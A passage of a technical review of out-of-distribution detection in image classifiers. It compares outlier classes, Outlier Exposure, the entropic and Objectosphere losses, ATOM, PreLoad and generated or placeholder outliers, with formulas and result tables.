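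Chen and colleagues support the rule with a theorem about a simple case, in which the known data form a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions and the detector accepts everything inside a ball. Outliers far from the cloud don't help to centre the ball, because even a badly centred ball excludes them. Using outliers just outside the cloud, which a badly centred ball can include, reduces the number of known examples needed to place the ball. With a suitable margin, that number grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ instead of $d^{3/4}$. In 10,000 dimensions, this reduces the number needed by a factor of ten, ignoring constants and logarithms.

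### Results with and without perturbation

The table gives average FPR95 over six outlier datasets. ACET trains an ordinary network to have low confidence on altered outliers. The attack took 40 steps, had full access to the network, and could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels.

| Method | CIFAR-10: unaltered | CIFAR-10: altered | CIFAR-100: unaltered | CIFAR-100: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
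| Maximum softmax | 50.5% | 100% | 78.1% | 100% |
| Outlier Exposure | 3.7% | 99.9% | 49.2% | 100% |
| Several reject outputs (Mohseni and colleagues) | 2.8% | 99.98% | 43.4% | 100% |
| ACET | 12.3% | 74.5% | 50.9% | 76.3% |
| ATOM without selection | 2.7% | 44.3% | 51.5% | 70.3% |
| ATOM without altered outliers | 1.9% | 99.9% | 36.9% | 99.97% |
| ATOM | 1.7% | 20.6% | 32.3% | 38.7% |

Every method in the table that did not train on altered outliers accepted nearly all of them, including methods that rejected over 96% of unaltered ones. Methods with a reject output were as vulnerable as those trained to give uniform outputs. ATOM trains on altered outliers but never alters the known images, so it kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 95.2% against 94.4% for an ordinary classifier.

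The contribution of selection is less certain. On CIFAR-10, it appears to halve the acceptance of altered outliers, from 44.3% to 20.6%. But when Chen and colleagues set q to 0.75, so that ATOM trained only on the easiest quarter, it accepted 21.9%, almost as few as with their preferred setting. If difficulty explained the gain, the easiest quarter should have done worse than a random sample. They ran each experiment only once, and results varied widely between datasets. The preferred version accepted 0.4% of altered scenes when they were cropped to size and 52.8% when they were shrunk. Part of the apparent gain may therefore be chance.

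A better pool of outliers also narrows ATOM's lead over ACET. With random ImageNet crops instead of Tiny Images, ATOM accepted 7.5% of altered outliers on CIFAR-10 and 18.3% on CIFAR-100, while ACET accepted 17.1% and 26.2%. ATOM's lead on CIFAR-10 shrank from 54 percentage points to under 10.

Other attacks succeeded against ATOM more often than those in the table. A longer gradient attack with several restarts raised the share of outliers that ATOM accepted from 20.6% to 26.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.7% to 45.1% on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues also applied 75 ordinary corruptions, such as blur, noise and weather effects, to each outlier and kept the version with the lowest outlier probability. This requires no knowledge of the network's internals, yet ATOM accepted 25% of these images on CIFAR-10 and 93% on CIFAR-100.

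### Later tests and methods

ATOM does not address attacks on legitimate images, such as a stop sign that an attacker may want the system to reject. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey of the field, requires a robust detector to accept known images and reject outliers whether or not someone has altered them. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) altered both known images and outliers, directly targeting the detection score. With changes limited to 8 brightness steps on CIFAR-10, almost all the earlier defences they tested had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, because such an attack can make outliers score as more familiar than known images.

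A toy example in the same work suggests that the two goals conflict. Training on altered outliers moves the boundary closer to the known data, so an outlier must be altered more before the detector accepts it, and a known image less before the detector rejects it. Training on altered known images has the opposite effect. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained on altered versions of both, added generated outliers and used features from an adversarially trained network. Their detector clearly outperformed the earlier ones under attack, so ATOM's results are no longer a good measure of what is possible. More recent work on the problem includes *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026).

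Much of the later work on unaltered outliers refines Outlier Exposure instead of adding an output. Like Mohseni and colleagues, *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) blends known images with outliers, but it mixes logits instead of pixels. *AOE* (2026) drops the requirement of equal probabilities, so a photograph of a wolf can keep slightly more probability for "dog" than for "truck". *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for plant diseases, gives a practical reason to avoid a new output. Adding an outlier class to a network already tuned for the task disrupted its features, so the researchers had to start again from a general-purpose network, whereas Outlier Exposure could continue from the tuned one.

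Training on unrelated photographs can also harm the classifier in ways the usual tests miss. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) applied Outlier Exposure to a CIFAR-10 network, using ImageNet photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most datasets of unfamiliar objects, though not on MNIST digits. But when the test images showed the known classes under changed conditions, accuracy fell by more than 10%. An outlier class could plausibly cause the same harm, because it also trains the network to treat unfamiliar-looking images as belonging to none of the known classes.

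## Unseen alphabets as a test of the outlier class

Dhamija and colleagues found no formal test of an outlier class on kinds of input missing from its training, so they ran one in 2018. They trained a network to label MNIST digits, using handwritten Latin letters as the training outliers, and then gave it 10,032 characters of Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali. They compared the outlier class with two loss functions of their own, which use the same letters but don't add an output to the network.

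### Known and unknown unknowns

Dhamija and colleagues divide the classes a network should reject into two groups. Known unknowns are the classes that supply the training outliers, in this case Latin letters. Unknown unknowns are all the rest, which appear only when the network is in use. A test on new images of Latin letters would show whether the network had learned its outliers, but the Devanagari result matters more because a digit classifier could receive endless other kinds of input.

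Other researchers use these terms differently or avoid them. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines known unknowns by what a model is aware of, so the term includes classes that the model allows for but that are absent from its training data. In *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) call the training outliers "negative" classes because they found "known unknown" more confusing than helpful.

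### One region for everything unfamiliar

The last hidden layer of a network turns an image x into a feature vector F(x). Each logit is the dot product of this vector and a set of learned weights, $z_k = w_k \cdot F(x)$. An outlier class adds one more set of weights, and the network chooses that class only in the region of feature space where its logit is the largest. Dhamija and colleagues object that every outlier has to end up in that one region, however much it resembles a known class. Training pushes a handwritten l, which shares almost all its features with a 1, into the same region as a W, which shares very few. The network also uses capacity to learn features for inputs it will never have to identify.

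The objection is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Using several reject outputs should relieve the crowding, but Mohseni and colleagues found that their number made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

### Equal probabilities instead of an extra output

Their first alternative, the Entropic Open-Set loss, is a form of uniform-output training. It keeps the K original outputs and the usual loss on known inputs. On a training outlier u, the loss is minus the average log-probability over the known classes:

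$$J_E = \begin{cases} -\log p_y(x) & \text{for a known input } x \text{ with label } y \\ -\dfrac{1}{K}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(u) & \text{for a training outlier } u \end{cases}$$

The second line is lowest when every class has a probability of 1/K. The truck from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for horse, has a loss of 1.41, compared with a three-class minimum of ln 3, or 1.10. The slope of the loss for each logit is that class's probability minus 1/3, so a training step lowers the cat logit and raises the other two, horse the most. Outlier Exposure uses essentially the same loss with a different weight on the outliers, as van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*.

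The entropic loss may have an advantage over an outlier class when the known classes change from task to task. In *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition*, Berti, Pasquale and Natale (2026) gave a model examples of five actions, then had it label or reject a new video clip. The five actions changed with each task, so a known action in one task could be an outlier in the next. With one example per action, the stronger of their two models had an AUROC of 0.75 on UCF101 with an outlier class and 0.95 with the entropic loss. A fixed outlier region fits such a task badly, which may explain the gap. But on Diving48, a set of diving videos, the outlier class was slightly ahead, at 0.70 against 0.69.

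### Shrinking the feature vector

The second alternative builds on the tendency of ordinary networks to produce shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar inputs. In a digit network trained without outliers, the feature vector had an average length of 95 for digits and 32 for Devanagari characters. The vector's length scales all the logits. If the truck's feature vector were half as long, its logits would fall from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of "cat" would fall from 0.665 to 0.506. At length zero, all three probabilities would be equal, provided the last layer adds no constants to the logits.

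A zero vector therefore minimises the entropic loss on an outlier. In practice the loss shortened the average vector for Devanagari characters to 1.5, compared with 50 for digits. Some overlap remained, and nothing in the loss requires known inputs to have long vectors. The Objectosphere loss adds that requirement:

$$J_R = J_E + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert F(x)\rVert,\ 0)^2 & \text{for a known input } x \\ \lVert F(u)\rVert^2 & \text{for a training outlier } u \end{cases}$$

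Here ξ is the minimum length for known inputs and λ is the weight of the new term. If ξ is 50, a digit with a vector of length 40 adds a penalty of 100λ, and a letter with a vector of length 3 adds 9λ. The new term adds two settings to choose, ξ and λ. Dhamija and colleagues suggest training on half of the outlier classes and choosing the values that work best on the other half.

Objectosphere also sends all outliers to one place, the origin. *Moving Towards Open Set Incremental Learning* (2019) criticises this because it squeezes together rejected inputs that a system may later want to sort into new classes. The origin is still a sensible place for outliers if the system only has to reject them, since an input there gives no evidence for any class. The loss has also worked on data other than images. *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021)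 describes a network that identifies substances from scattered light. When the threshold was set to avoid all false positives, the network left 2.37% of known samples undecided with the entropic loss and 0.26% with Objectosphere.

### Counting correct labels at a fixed false positive rate

A detector can reject outliers well and still mislabel the inputs it accepts, and AUROC and FPR95 don't measure those errors. Dhamija and colleagues therefore measure two rates at each threshold θ. The false positive rate is the share of outliers for which some known class gets a probability of at least θ. The correct classification rate is the share of known inputs whose true class has the highest probability and whose probability for that class is above θ. The open-set classification rate curve plots the correct classification rate against the false positive rate as θ varies. The curve ends at the lowest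 threshold, where the network accepts every input and the correct classification rate equals the network's ordinary accuracy.

On the Devanagari test, the network can accept ten characters at a false positive rate of 0.001 but only one at 0.0001, so results at the stricter rate depend on a single character.

In a published reply to a conference reviewer, Dhamija and colleagues defended their new measure by arguing that average precision, the area under a precision-recall curve, hides what happens at the threshold someone will use. In data from an advertising competition, two algorithms had the same area, but one could never reach a precision above 0.5. AUROC can mislead in the same way. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, applied two detection scores to the same dog classifier. The highest logit had an AUROC of 0.979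 and OpenMax had 0.954, but at a false positive rate of 0.001 the classifier correctly accepted 21% of dogs with the highest logit and 36% with OpenMax.

However, the curve may understate how well an outlier class performs, because it uses only the probabilities of the known classes. Suppose one image gets 0.6 for the digit 3 and 0.4 for the outlier class, and another gets 0.6 for 3 and 0.4 for 5. Both score 0.6, although the second is probably a badly written digit. The outlier probability can therefore add information, although Bisgin and colleagues argue that it doesn't because a high value already forces the others down. The outlier class might have performed better with this probability as the detection score, but Dhamija and colleagues don't report that test.

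### Results on digits and photographs

The digit experiments used LeNet++, a small network whose feature vector has two numbers so that the features can be plotted. A second set of experiments used ResNet-18, with 1,024 features, to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The training outliers for this second set came from half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100. The table gives correct classification rates at a false positive rate of 0.001.

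| Known classes | Test outliers | Softmax | Outlier class | Entropic loss | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari | 0 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Digits | Printed letters | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

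The zero for softmax on Devanagari overstates the network's weakness, since the same network correctly accepts 90% of digits at a false positive rate of 0.1. The zero probably comes from rounding. In single-precision arithmetic, which is the usual choice, a probability rounds to exactly 1 when its logit exceeds the others by about 17. If more than ten Devanagari characters reach 1, no threshold can accept any digits without also accepting too many characters. Palechor and colleagues had the same problem on ImageNet, where some of their curves stop before reaching low false positive rates.

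What the outlier class learned carried over in part to a new alphabet, since most Devanagari characters fell in its region of feature space. Some others lay near the origin, where they do little harm, but many landed among neighbouring digits far from the origin and got high probabilities there. These characters are why the outlier class does badly at strict thresholds. At a false positive rate of 0.1, it scores 0.93 and the entropic loss scores 0.98, a much smaller gap.

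The order reversed when the test inputs were house numbers, and the outlier class beat the entropic loss at all four false positive rates that Dhamija and colleagues report. Ordinary softmax, trained without outliers, also beat the entropic loss at all four. Objectosphere beat the outlier class at two of the rates and lost at the other two. It led at all four when the researchers multiplied the softmax probability by the length of the feature vector, which raised its result at a false positive rate of 0.001 from 0.34 to 0.39. They give no results for this score with an outlier class, so some of that lead may come from the score rather than the loss.

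### Why letters protected against photographs

Dhamija and colleagues also trained the digit network with CIFAR photographs as the outliers. This did not make it robust to handwritten letters, although training on letters had made it robust to photographs. They give no figures for the failure, which they attribute to letters resembling digits more closely than photographs do.

A photograph fills the frame with texture, while a digit is a few strokes on a plain background, so a network can reject photographs by detecting texture. Once it does, the slope of the loss on them is close to zero, and it learns almost nothing more from them. Dhamija and colleagues removed another easy clue by inverting the MNIST images so that every dataset had dark marks on a light background. Letters are also made of strokes, so to reject them the network has to learn which arrangements of strokes make a digit.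 Photographs lack those arrangements too, so training on letters can also help the network reject photographs. The outlier class of Grosse and colleagues showed the same asymmetry, since training on a few misplaced pixels helped it detect a grey background, but not the reverse.

The letters account for only part of the result on photographs, because photographs are an easy test for a digit classifier, and ordinary softmax already reached 0.86 without outliers.

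Training outliers can also be too close to the known classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues trained digit networks with the letters a to m as outliers and tested them on n to z. The training letters include i and l, which can look exactly like a 1. At a threshold chosen to balance accepting digits and rejecting letters, an ordinary network correctly accepted 94–98% of 1s, depending on the detection score. This fell to 66–87% with the entropic loss and 58–89% with Objectosphere. They attribute the drop to "magnitude collapse", in which the losses shrink the feature vectors of similar digits along with those of letters.

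They recommend an outlier class instead. Training it means giving its outliers a high probability, which requires long feature vectors, so the training doesn't pull features towards the origin. But it correctly accepted only 67% of 1s with one of the scores, and 95% at best. An outlier class avoids the collapse, but no loss can train a network to accept every 1 and reject every l when the two are the same stroke.

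### Near outliers on ImageNet

Palechor and colleagues applied the lesson about letters by choosing training outliers close to the known classes. In one of their three tests, the known classes are 116 dog breeds, the training outliers are other four-legged animals, and the unseen outliers include vehicles, food and tools.

When Bisgin and colleagues ran this test, the outlier class helped mainly with known unknowns. At a false positive rate of 0.1, it raised the correct classification rate from 0.44 to 0.62 against new photographs of the animals used as training outliers. Against the unseen objects, the rate was 0.55 with or without the outlier class. The entropic loss reached 0.68 against the animals and 0.67 against the unseen objects. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.001, the outlier class raised the rate against the unseen objects from 0.08 to 0.15, but the entropic loss reached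 0.17. Bisgin and colleagues concluded that a separate class for outliers was not a good idea.

Their comparison put the outlier class at a disadvantage because they weighted each class by the inverse of its size. There were about 70,000 outliers but only 1,000 photographs of each breed, so each outlier counted about a seventieth as much as a dog photograph, and all the outliers together made up under 1% of the loss. In a perfectly fitted network, this weighting would lower the outlier logit by ln 70, or about 4.2. The entropic loss gave every outlier full weight. Palechor's and Bisgin's groups both acknowledge that the weights may have affected the results.

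Van den Bergh and colleagues later used the same three tests and trained the outlier class with the unweighted loss. The table compares correct classification rates on unseen outliers at a false positive rate of 0.1. The last column shows results for Outlier Exposure's version of the entropic loss.

| Known classes; training outliers; unseen outliers | Bisgin and colleagues: softmax, outlier class, entropic loss | van den Bergh and colleagues: softmax, outlier class, entropic loss |
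|---|---|---|
| Dogs; other four-legged animals; non-animals | 0.550, 0.547, 0.667 | 0.718, 0.774, 0.776 |
| Hunting dogs; other hunting dogs; other four-legged animals | 0.440, 0.397, 0.476 | 0.505, 0.558, 0.548 |
| Mixed; mixed; mixed | 0.540, 0.549, 0.568 | 0.649, 0.656, 0.669 |

With full weight on the outliers, the outlier class roughly matched the entropic loss and beat softmax in all three tests. The two studies also used different optimisers and stopping rules, so the weights may not explain the whole change. In the last test, where all three groups of classes come from the same broad categories, training with outliers made little difference in either study.

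### How much depends on two dimensions

Using only two features makes a classifier easy to plot but unusual. If the last layer has no bias terms, each class occupies a wedge of the plane with its tip at the origin. Ten digits and an outlier class make eleven wedges, so the outlier wedge can border only two digits. A Devanagari character that resembles one of the other eight digits therefore cannot lie both just outside that digit's wedge and inside the outlier wedge. With 1,024 features, the outlier region can border all ten digits, so the objection to forcing all outliers into one region is much stronger for two features than for an ordinary network.

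The two-dimensional feature space also favours the entropic loss. Making ten logits equal imposes nine conditions on the feature vector. With two features, normally only the zero vector meets them, so the loss sends outliers to the origin even without Objectosphere's extra term. With 1,024 features, the vectors that meet the conditions form a space of at least 1,015 dimensions, and many of them are long. Dhamija and colleagues warn that a small step away from such a vector can quickly make the probabilities unequal. This difference may explain why the entropic loss did so well on Devanagari and so badly on house numbers. They suspect that the narrow feature space also explains why the entropic loss matched or beat Objectosphere from some random starts.

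Their two sets of experiments cannot isolate the effect of the number of features, because the images, the network and the outliers also changed. Van den Bergh and colleagues, who also plotted digits and letters in two dimensions, caution against extrapolating from such plots to wider networks.

Their results on small photographs are closer to a fair test. They trained networks without the two-feature restriction on four CIFAR-10 classes, using fifty CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and fifty others as the unseen test. At a false positive rate of 0.001, the average correct classification rate over five trials was 0.32 for softmax, 0.65 for the outlier class, 0.67 for the entropic loss and 0.70 for Objectosphere. The difference between the outlier class and the entropic loss was smaller than the variation between trials. On Devanagari the difference was 0.43, and much of that was probably due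 to the two-dimensional feature space. Dhamija and colleagues' released code also supports the original LeNet, so rerunning the Devanagari test with that network would be a simple way to check.

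## Outlier classes built without real outliers

Finding good training outliers is most of the work in building an outlier class, and the experiments with letters and photographs show how much the results depend on which outliers are used. Making outliers from the known data, by placing them just outside it, would be easier, but it would work only if a network that learned to reject those points also rejected everything farther out. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* on a problem with only two input values, where a plot can show a large part of the input space.

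One experiment used two round clusters as its known data, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1. Any point more than three standard deviations from both centres counted as out-of-distribution. The training outliers lay close around the clusters. One network learned to put them in an outlier class, and the other learned to give them equal probabilities of belonging to each cluster. The test points came from a square reaching from −50 to 50 on each axis, of which the clusters fill about 0.6%. The network with the outlier class detected the distant points. The other network assigned many of them to a cluster with high confidence, although it had been trained to give equal probabilities just outside the clusters.

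Vernekar and colleagues show these results as plots and give no error rates. They got similar results with other layer sizes and more input dimensions.

### Why confidence grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this kind of confidence is almost unavoidable. Most image classifiers of the time used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

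Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number t, which moves it outward along a ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit follows a straight line:

$$z_k(tx) = s_k t + a_k$$

where $s_k$ is the slope for class k in that direction and $a_k$ is a constant. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of the others without limit, and its softmax probability approaches one. The only exception is an exact tie for the steepest slope, which ordinary training has no reason to produce. Dividing all the logits by a constant, as some detectors do, only delays the result.

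A classifier can give equal outputs on training outliers near the data and still be nearly certain of one class farther away. Suppose two known classes have the logits 0.5t − 5 and 0.4t − 4 along some ray, and a training outlier lies at t = 10. Both logits are zero there, so each class gets 50%, which minimizes the uniform-output loss. At t = 50 the first class's logit is 4 higher than the second's, and the first class gets 98%. At t = 100 it gets 99.99%.

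The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. To see whether the effect still matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by increasing factors until ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. When they clipped the scaled images back to the valid range, the networks' confidence still exceeded 95% on at least 98.7% of them.

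The ACET training method teaches a network to be unsure about noise and altered noise. It removed nearly all the confident mistakes on clipped images for CIFAR-10 and all of them for CIFAR-100. But it didn't change how the CIFAR-100 network behaved far from the region that training covered. The network still reached 99.9% confidence on unclipped noise scaled up by a median factor of 9.9, the same factor as for the ordinary network.

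### What an outlier class can promise

Uniform outputs far from the data would require the steepest known classes to have exactly equal slopes in every region that extends to infinity. An outlier class only needs to have the steepest slope, which is a much weaker condition. In the example, an outlier logit of 0.6t − 1 is 5 at the training outlier and stays above the logits of both known classes for all larger t.

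However, an outlier logit of 0.3t + 2 is also 5 at t = 10. The first known class then overtakes the outlier class at t = 35 and gets 94% of the probability at t = 50. The loss doesn't prevent this, because it is the same on that training outlier. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that they have an intuition but no guarantee. The intuition is reasonable, because the outlier logit has to overtake the known logits on the way out of a cluster, and its lead will keep growing if the slopes don't change much afterwards.

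Their second experiment spread the training outliers over the whole square. Both networks then rejected the test outliers well, and neither was clearly better. The outlier class's advantage had been in generalizing from nearby outliers to distant ones, which was unnecessary now that the training outliers covered the square. But covering the input space this way, like placing negative points by hand as Vasconcelos did, doesn't scale to images with hundreds of pixels.

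### An extra logit that must win in the end

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, replaced the intuition with a proof by changing the formula for the outlier logit. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the features F(x) in the last hidden layer. Their method, PreLoad, squares the features first and allows only positive weights:

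$$z_{K+1}(x) = \sum_j w_j F_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0$$

Far out along a ray, the features of a ReLU network grow in proportion to t, so the known logits grow at most in proportion to t, while the outlier logit grows with t². If a known logit is 5t and the outlier logit is 0.01t², the known logit is larger until t = 500, and the outlier logit is larger after that. The proof establishes that the outlier logit eventually becomes the largest, but it doesn't establish how large t must be for this to happen.

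It also needs the features to keep growing. If they level off along some ray, no known class's probability can approach 100%, but the outlier class may not get the highest probability either. Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, bounds the logits and so prevents arbitrarily high confidence even without an extra output, though a network with bounded logits can still make very confident mistakes.

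Near the training data, the squared formula can give outliers too low a score. Its lowest value is b, when every feature is zero, and Dhamija and colleagues found that ordinary networks tend to give unfamiliar images short feature vectors. The network therefore has to learn features that become large for nearby outliers. PreLoad learns these features from 300,000 real images, so only its behaviour far from the training data is independent of real outliers.

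The table gives FPR95 averaged over five runs. The far-away inputs were noise images moved 10,000 units in a random direction. The realistic figures are averages over six test sets, including two kinds of noise. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Known classes | Far away: outlier class | Far away: Outlier Exposure | Far away: PreLoad | Realistic: outlier class | Realistic: Outlier Exposure | Realistic: PreLoad |
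|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2.2% | 31.7% | 2.3% |
| SVHN | 80.0% | 85.4% | 0% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 100% | 0% | 5.7% | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 100% | 0% | 27.5% | 60.2% | 25.9% |

In each run on the last three datasets, the plain outlier class seems to have either succeeded or failed completely. For CIFAR-10, the average of 40% and its error bar of 24.5 are exactly what two runs at 100% and three at zero would give. Direction also mattered on MNIST, where the outlier class caught every noise image that the researchers scaled up, which keeps all pixels positive, but almost none that they moved in random directions. So an outlier class can cover the distant regions, as Vernekar and colleagues argued, but its success may depend on the random start.

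On the realistic tests, PreLoad did about as well as a plain outlier class. The guarantee has little downside, but it also adds little for photographs, because pixel values have a fixed maximum, and the far-away inputs were many times above it. It would be more useful for inputs without a natural limit, such as readings from a faulty factory sensor.

### Outliers from noise and from a generator

Noise is the easiest artificial outlier to generate, but training on it doesn't help a network detect every kind of outlier. When Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give uniform outputs on blurred noise, its FPR95 fell from 78.3% to 14.6% on house numbers but rose slightly on CIFAR-100 photographs, from 71.5% to 72.0%, and on scenes, from 66.7% to 68.0%. Noise apparently didn't teach the network how one kind of natural photograph differs from another.

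Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tried to generate outliers at the edge of the known data instead. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator G makes images and a discriminator D learns to tell them from real ones. Their version adds a term that depends on the classifier:

$$\min_G \max_D \ \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{u \sim G}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid u)\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{u \sim G}\left[\log(1 - D(u))\right]$$

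The first term measures how far the classifier's probabilities for a generated image u are from equal, so minimising it moves the generator towards images that belong to no particular class. The other two terms are the usual GAN objective and keep the images close to the known data. Together, the three terms should lead the generator to produce images just outside the known data. Training alternates between the GAN and the classifier, which learns to give every class equal probability on the generated images.

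The method lowered FPR95 on scenes from 53.7% to 1.1% for a house-number classifier and from 86.0% to 60.9% for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Whether it beat training on real outliers depended on which outliers were used. Training the CIFAR-10 classifier on real house numbers left its FPR95 on scenes at 89.5%, far worse than with the GAN, but training the house-number classifier on real CIFAR-10 photographs lowered its FPR95 to zero, slightly better than with the GAN. The comparison with real data is imperfect because Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each outlier dataset to choose settings such as β.

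They also tried an outlier class, though not with generated images. It rejected 99.6% of house numbers, which were its training outliers, but no small ImageNet photographs, scenes or noise images when the threshold accepted 95% of known images. They blame the extra class for overfitting. But uniform-output training on the same house numbers rejected only about 10% of the photographs and scenes, and an ordinary network rejected about 14%. House numbers were also the poor choice in Abbasi and colleagues' experiments, so the outliers probably deserve more of the blame than the extra output. (The text names house numbers as the known data in this test, but the figures match the CIFAR-10 classifier.)

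### Covering the whole boundary

Lee and colleagues based their method on a two-dimensional experiment in which they trained a network to give uniform outputs on 100 outliers. When the outliers were spread over a square from −50 to 50, the network stayed overconfident near the known data. It was confident only on the known data when the outliers came from a smaller square, from −20 to 20. They concluded that the effect of nearby outliers might spread outward.

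This seems to contradict Vernekar and colleagues' result, but the two tests differ in how far the network had to extrapolate. The smaller square filled a broad area around the data, whereas the Vernekar outliers followed the edges of the clusters. The theorem also gives no distance at which confidence must return, so a plot that stops at 50 may be too small to show it.

The generator had a more serious problem. Lee and colleagues showed that it produces points all around the known data by guiding it with a classifier they had already trained on outliers from the surrounding area. A method for producing outliers can't assume that they are already available. When Vernekar and colleagues trained the GAN and the classifier together from the start, the generated points were close to the clusters but covered only part of the boundary, even after much tuning. They expected the gaps to be worse in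 higher dimensions.

The objective helps explain the gaps because its first term scores each generated image separately, so a generator can score well by returning many versions of the same ambiguous image. Lee and colleagues tested an extra term that penalises similarity between generated images. With this term, the CIFAR-10 classifier rejected 49.1% of scenes, up from 39.1%, but 13.2% of house numbers, down from 25.4%.

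Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, got more variety by starting from real training images. They trained an encoder E, which turns an image into a short code, and a generator G, which turns a code back into an image. For each starting image x, they searched for a nearby code v whose image an ordinary classifier would not recognise:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v \ \lVert v - E(x) \rVert^2 + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(G(v))}\Big)$$

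The first term keeps the new code close to the original. The second is the loss for an outlier class with a constant logit of zero, much like the earliest "none of the above" output. This second term is 6.41 for the cat photograph from the first worked example, with logits of 6, 5 and 4, and 2.49 for the truck, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The search can therefore make a squared change of up to 3.92 in the code to get from the first set of logits to the second.

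The counterfactual objective also avoids a fault in the GAN's first term, which depends only on whether the probabilities are equal. An image with three logits of 6 satisfies that term perfectly, though it may be an ambiguous member of a known class. The counterfactual objective requires all the logits to be low. However, it still relies on the classifier to identify what lies outside the known classes, and the classifier may give high logits to the images most useful for training the outlier class.

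Neal and colleagues labelled the resulting images K+1 and trained a new classifier with an outlier class. Its AUROC was 0.910 on house numbers and 0.699 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.886 and 0.677 for maximum softmax. The CIFAR-10 gain is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.038 across the five random choices of known classes, so it is weak evidence by itself.

### Placeholders inside the network

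Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, did without the generator. Their method, PROSER, adds an outlier output to an ordinary trained classifier and continues training with two new losses.

The first loss uses only known images. For each one, the network must rank the correct class first and the outlier class second:

$$L_1 = \ell\big(z(x),\, y\big) + \beta\, \ell\big(z(x) \setminus y,\; K+1\big)$$

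Here ℓ is cross-entropy and z(x) \ y means the outputs with the correct class masked out. For the cat photograph, the loss pushes the outlier logit above the 5 for dog but keeps it below the 6 for cat. The reasoning is that every known class is wrong for a truck, so an output trained to exceed those of all the wrong classes should be the largest. Images from the known classes can't confirm this, because each has a correct class.

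The second loss therefore adds artificial outliers. The network processes two images from different classes up to a middle layer, blends their features in random proportions and continues with the blend, which gets the label K+1. Abbasi and colleagues had averaged such pairs pixel by pixel. Zhou and colleagues blend features instead because a blend of pixels from two classes can land near a third, and labelling it an outlier would make the classifier worse at recognizing that class. Blending features also takes almost no extra computation. Zhou and colleagues add a constant to the outlier logit so that the classifier accepts 95% of validation images from the known classes.

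The table gives AUROC on tests where the unknown classes never appeared in training. The third row uses four CIFAR-10 classes as the known classes and 50 CIFAR-100 classes as the unknown ones. OpenMax, which computes an extra output after training, appears for comparison.

| Known classes | Maximum softmax | OpenMax | Counterfactual images | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six of ten house-number digits | 0.886 | 0.894 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
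| Six of ten CIFAR-10 classes | 0.677 | 0.695 | 0.699 | 0.891 |
| Four CIFAR-10 classes | 0.805 | 0.796 | 0.827 | 0.953 |
| 20 of 200 small ImageNet classes | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.586 | 0.693 |

Some of the gap between the last two columns may come from a better network or better training rather than from placeholders, because Zhou and colleagues took the other methods' figures from earlier papers and did not rerun them. Their comparison on CIFAR-100 is fairer because they compared versions of their own method. With 15 known classes, the extra output and the blended features each improved on thresholding softmax, and the combination did best. Using several outlier outputs also helped. Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 it was 92.6%, compared with 92.8% for an ordinary network.

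### Whether synthetic outliers now match real ones

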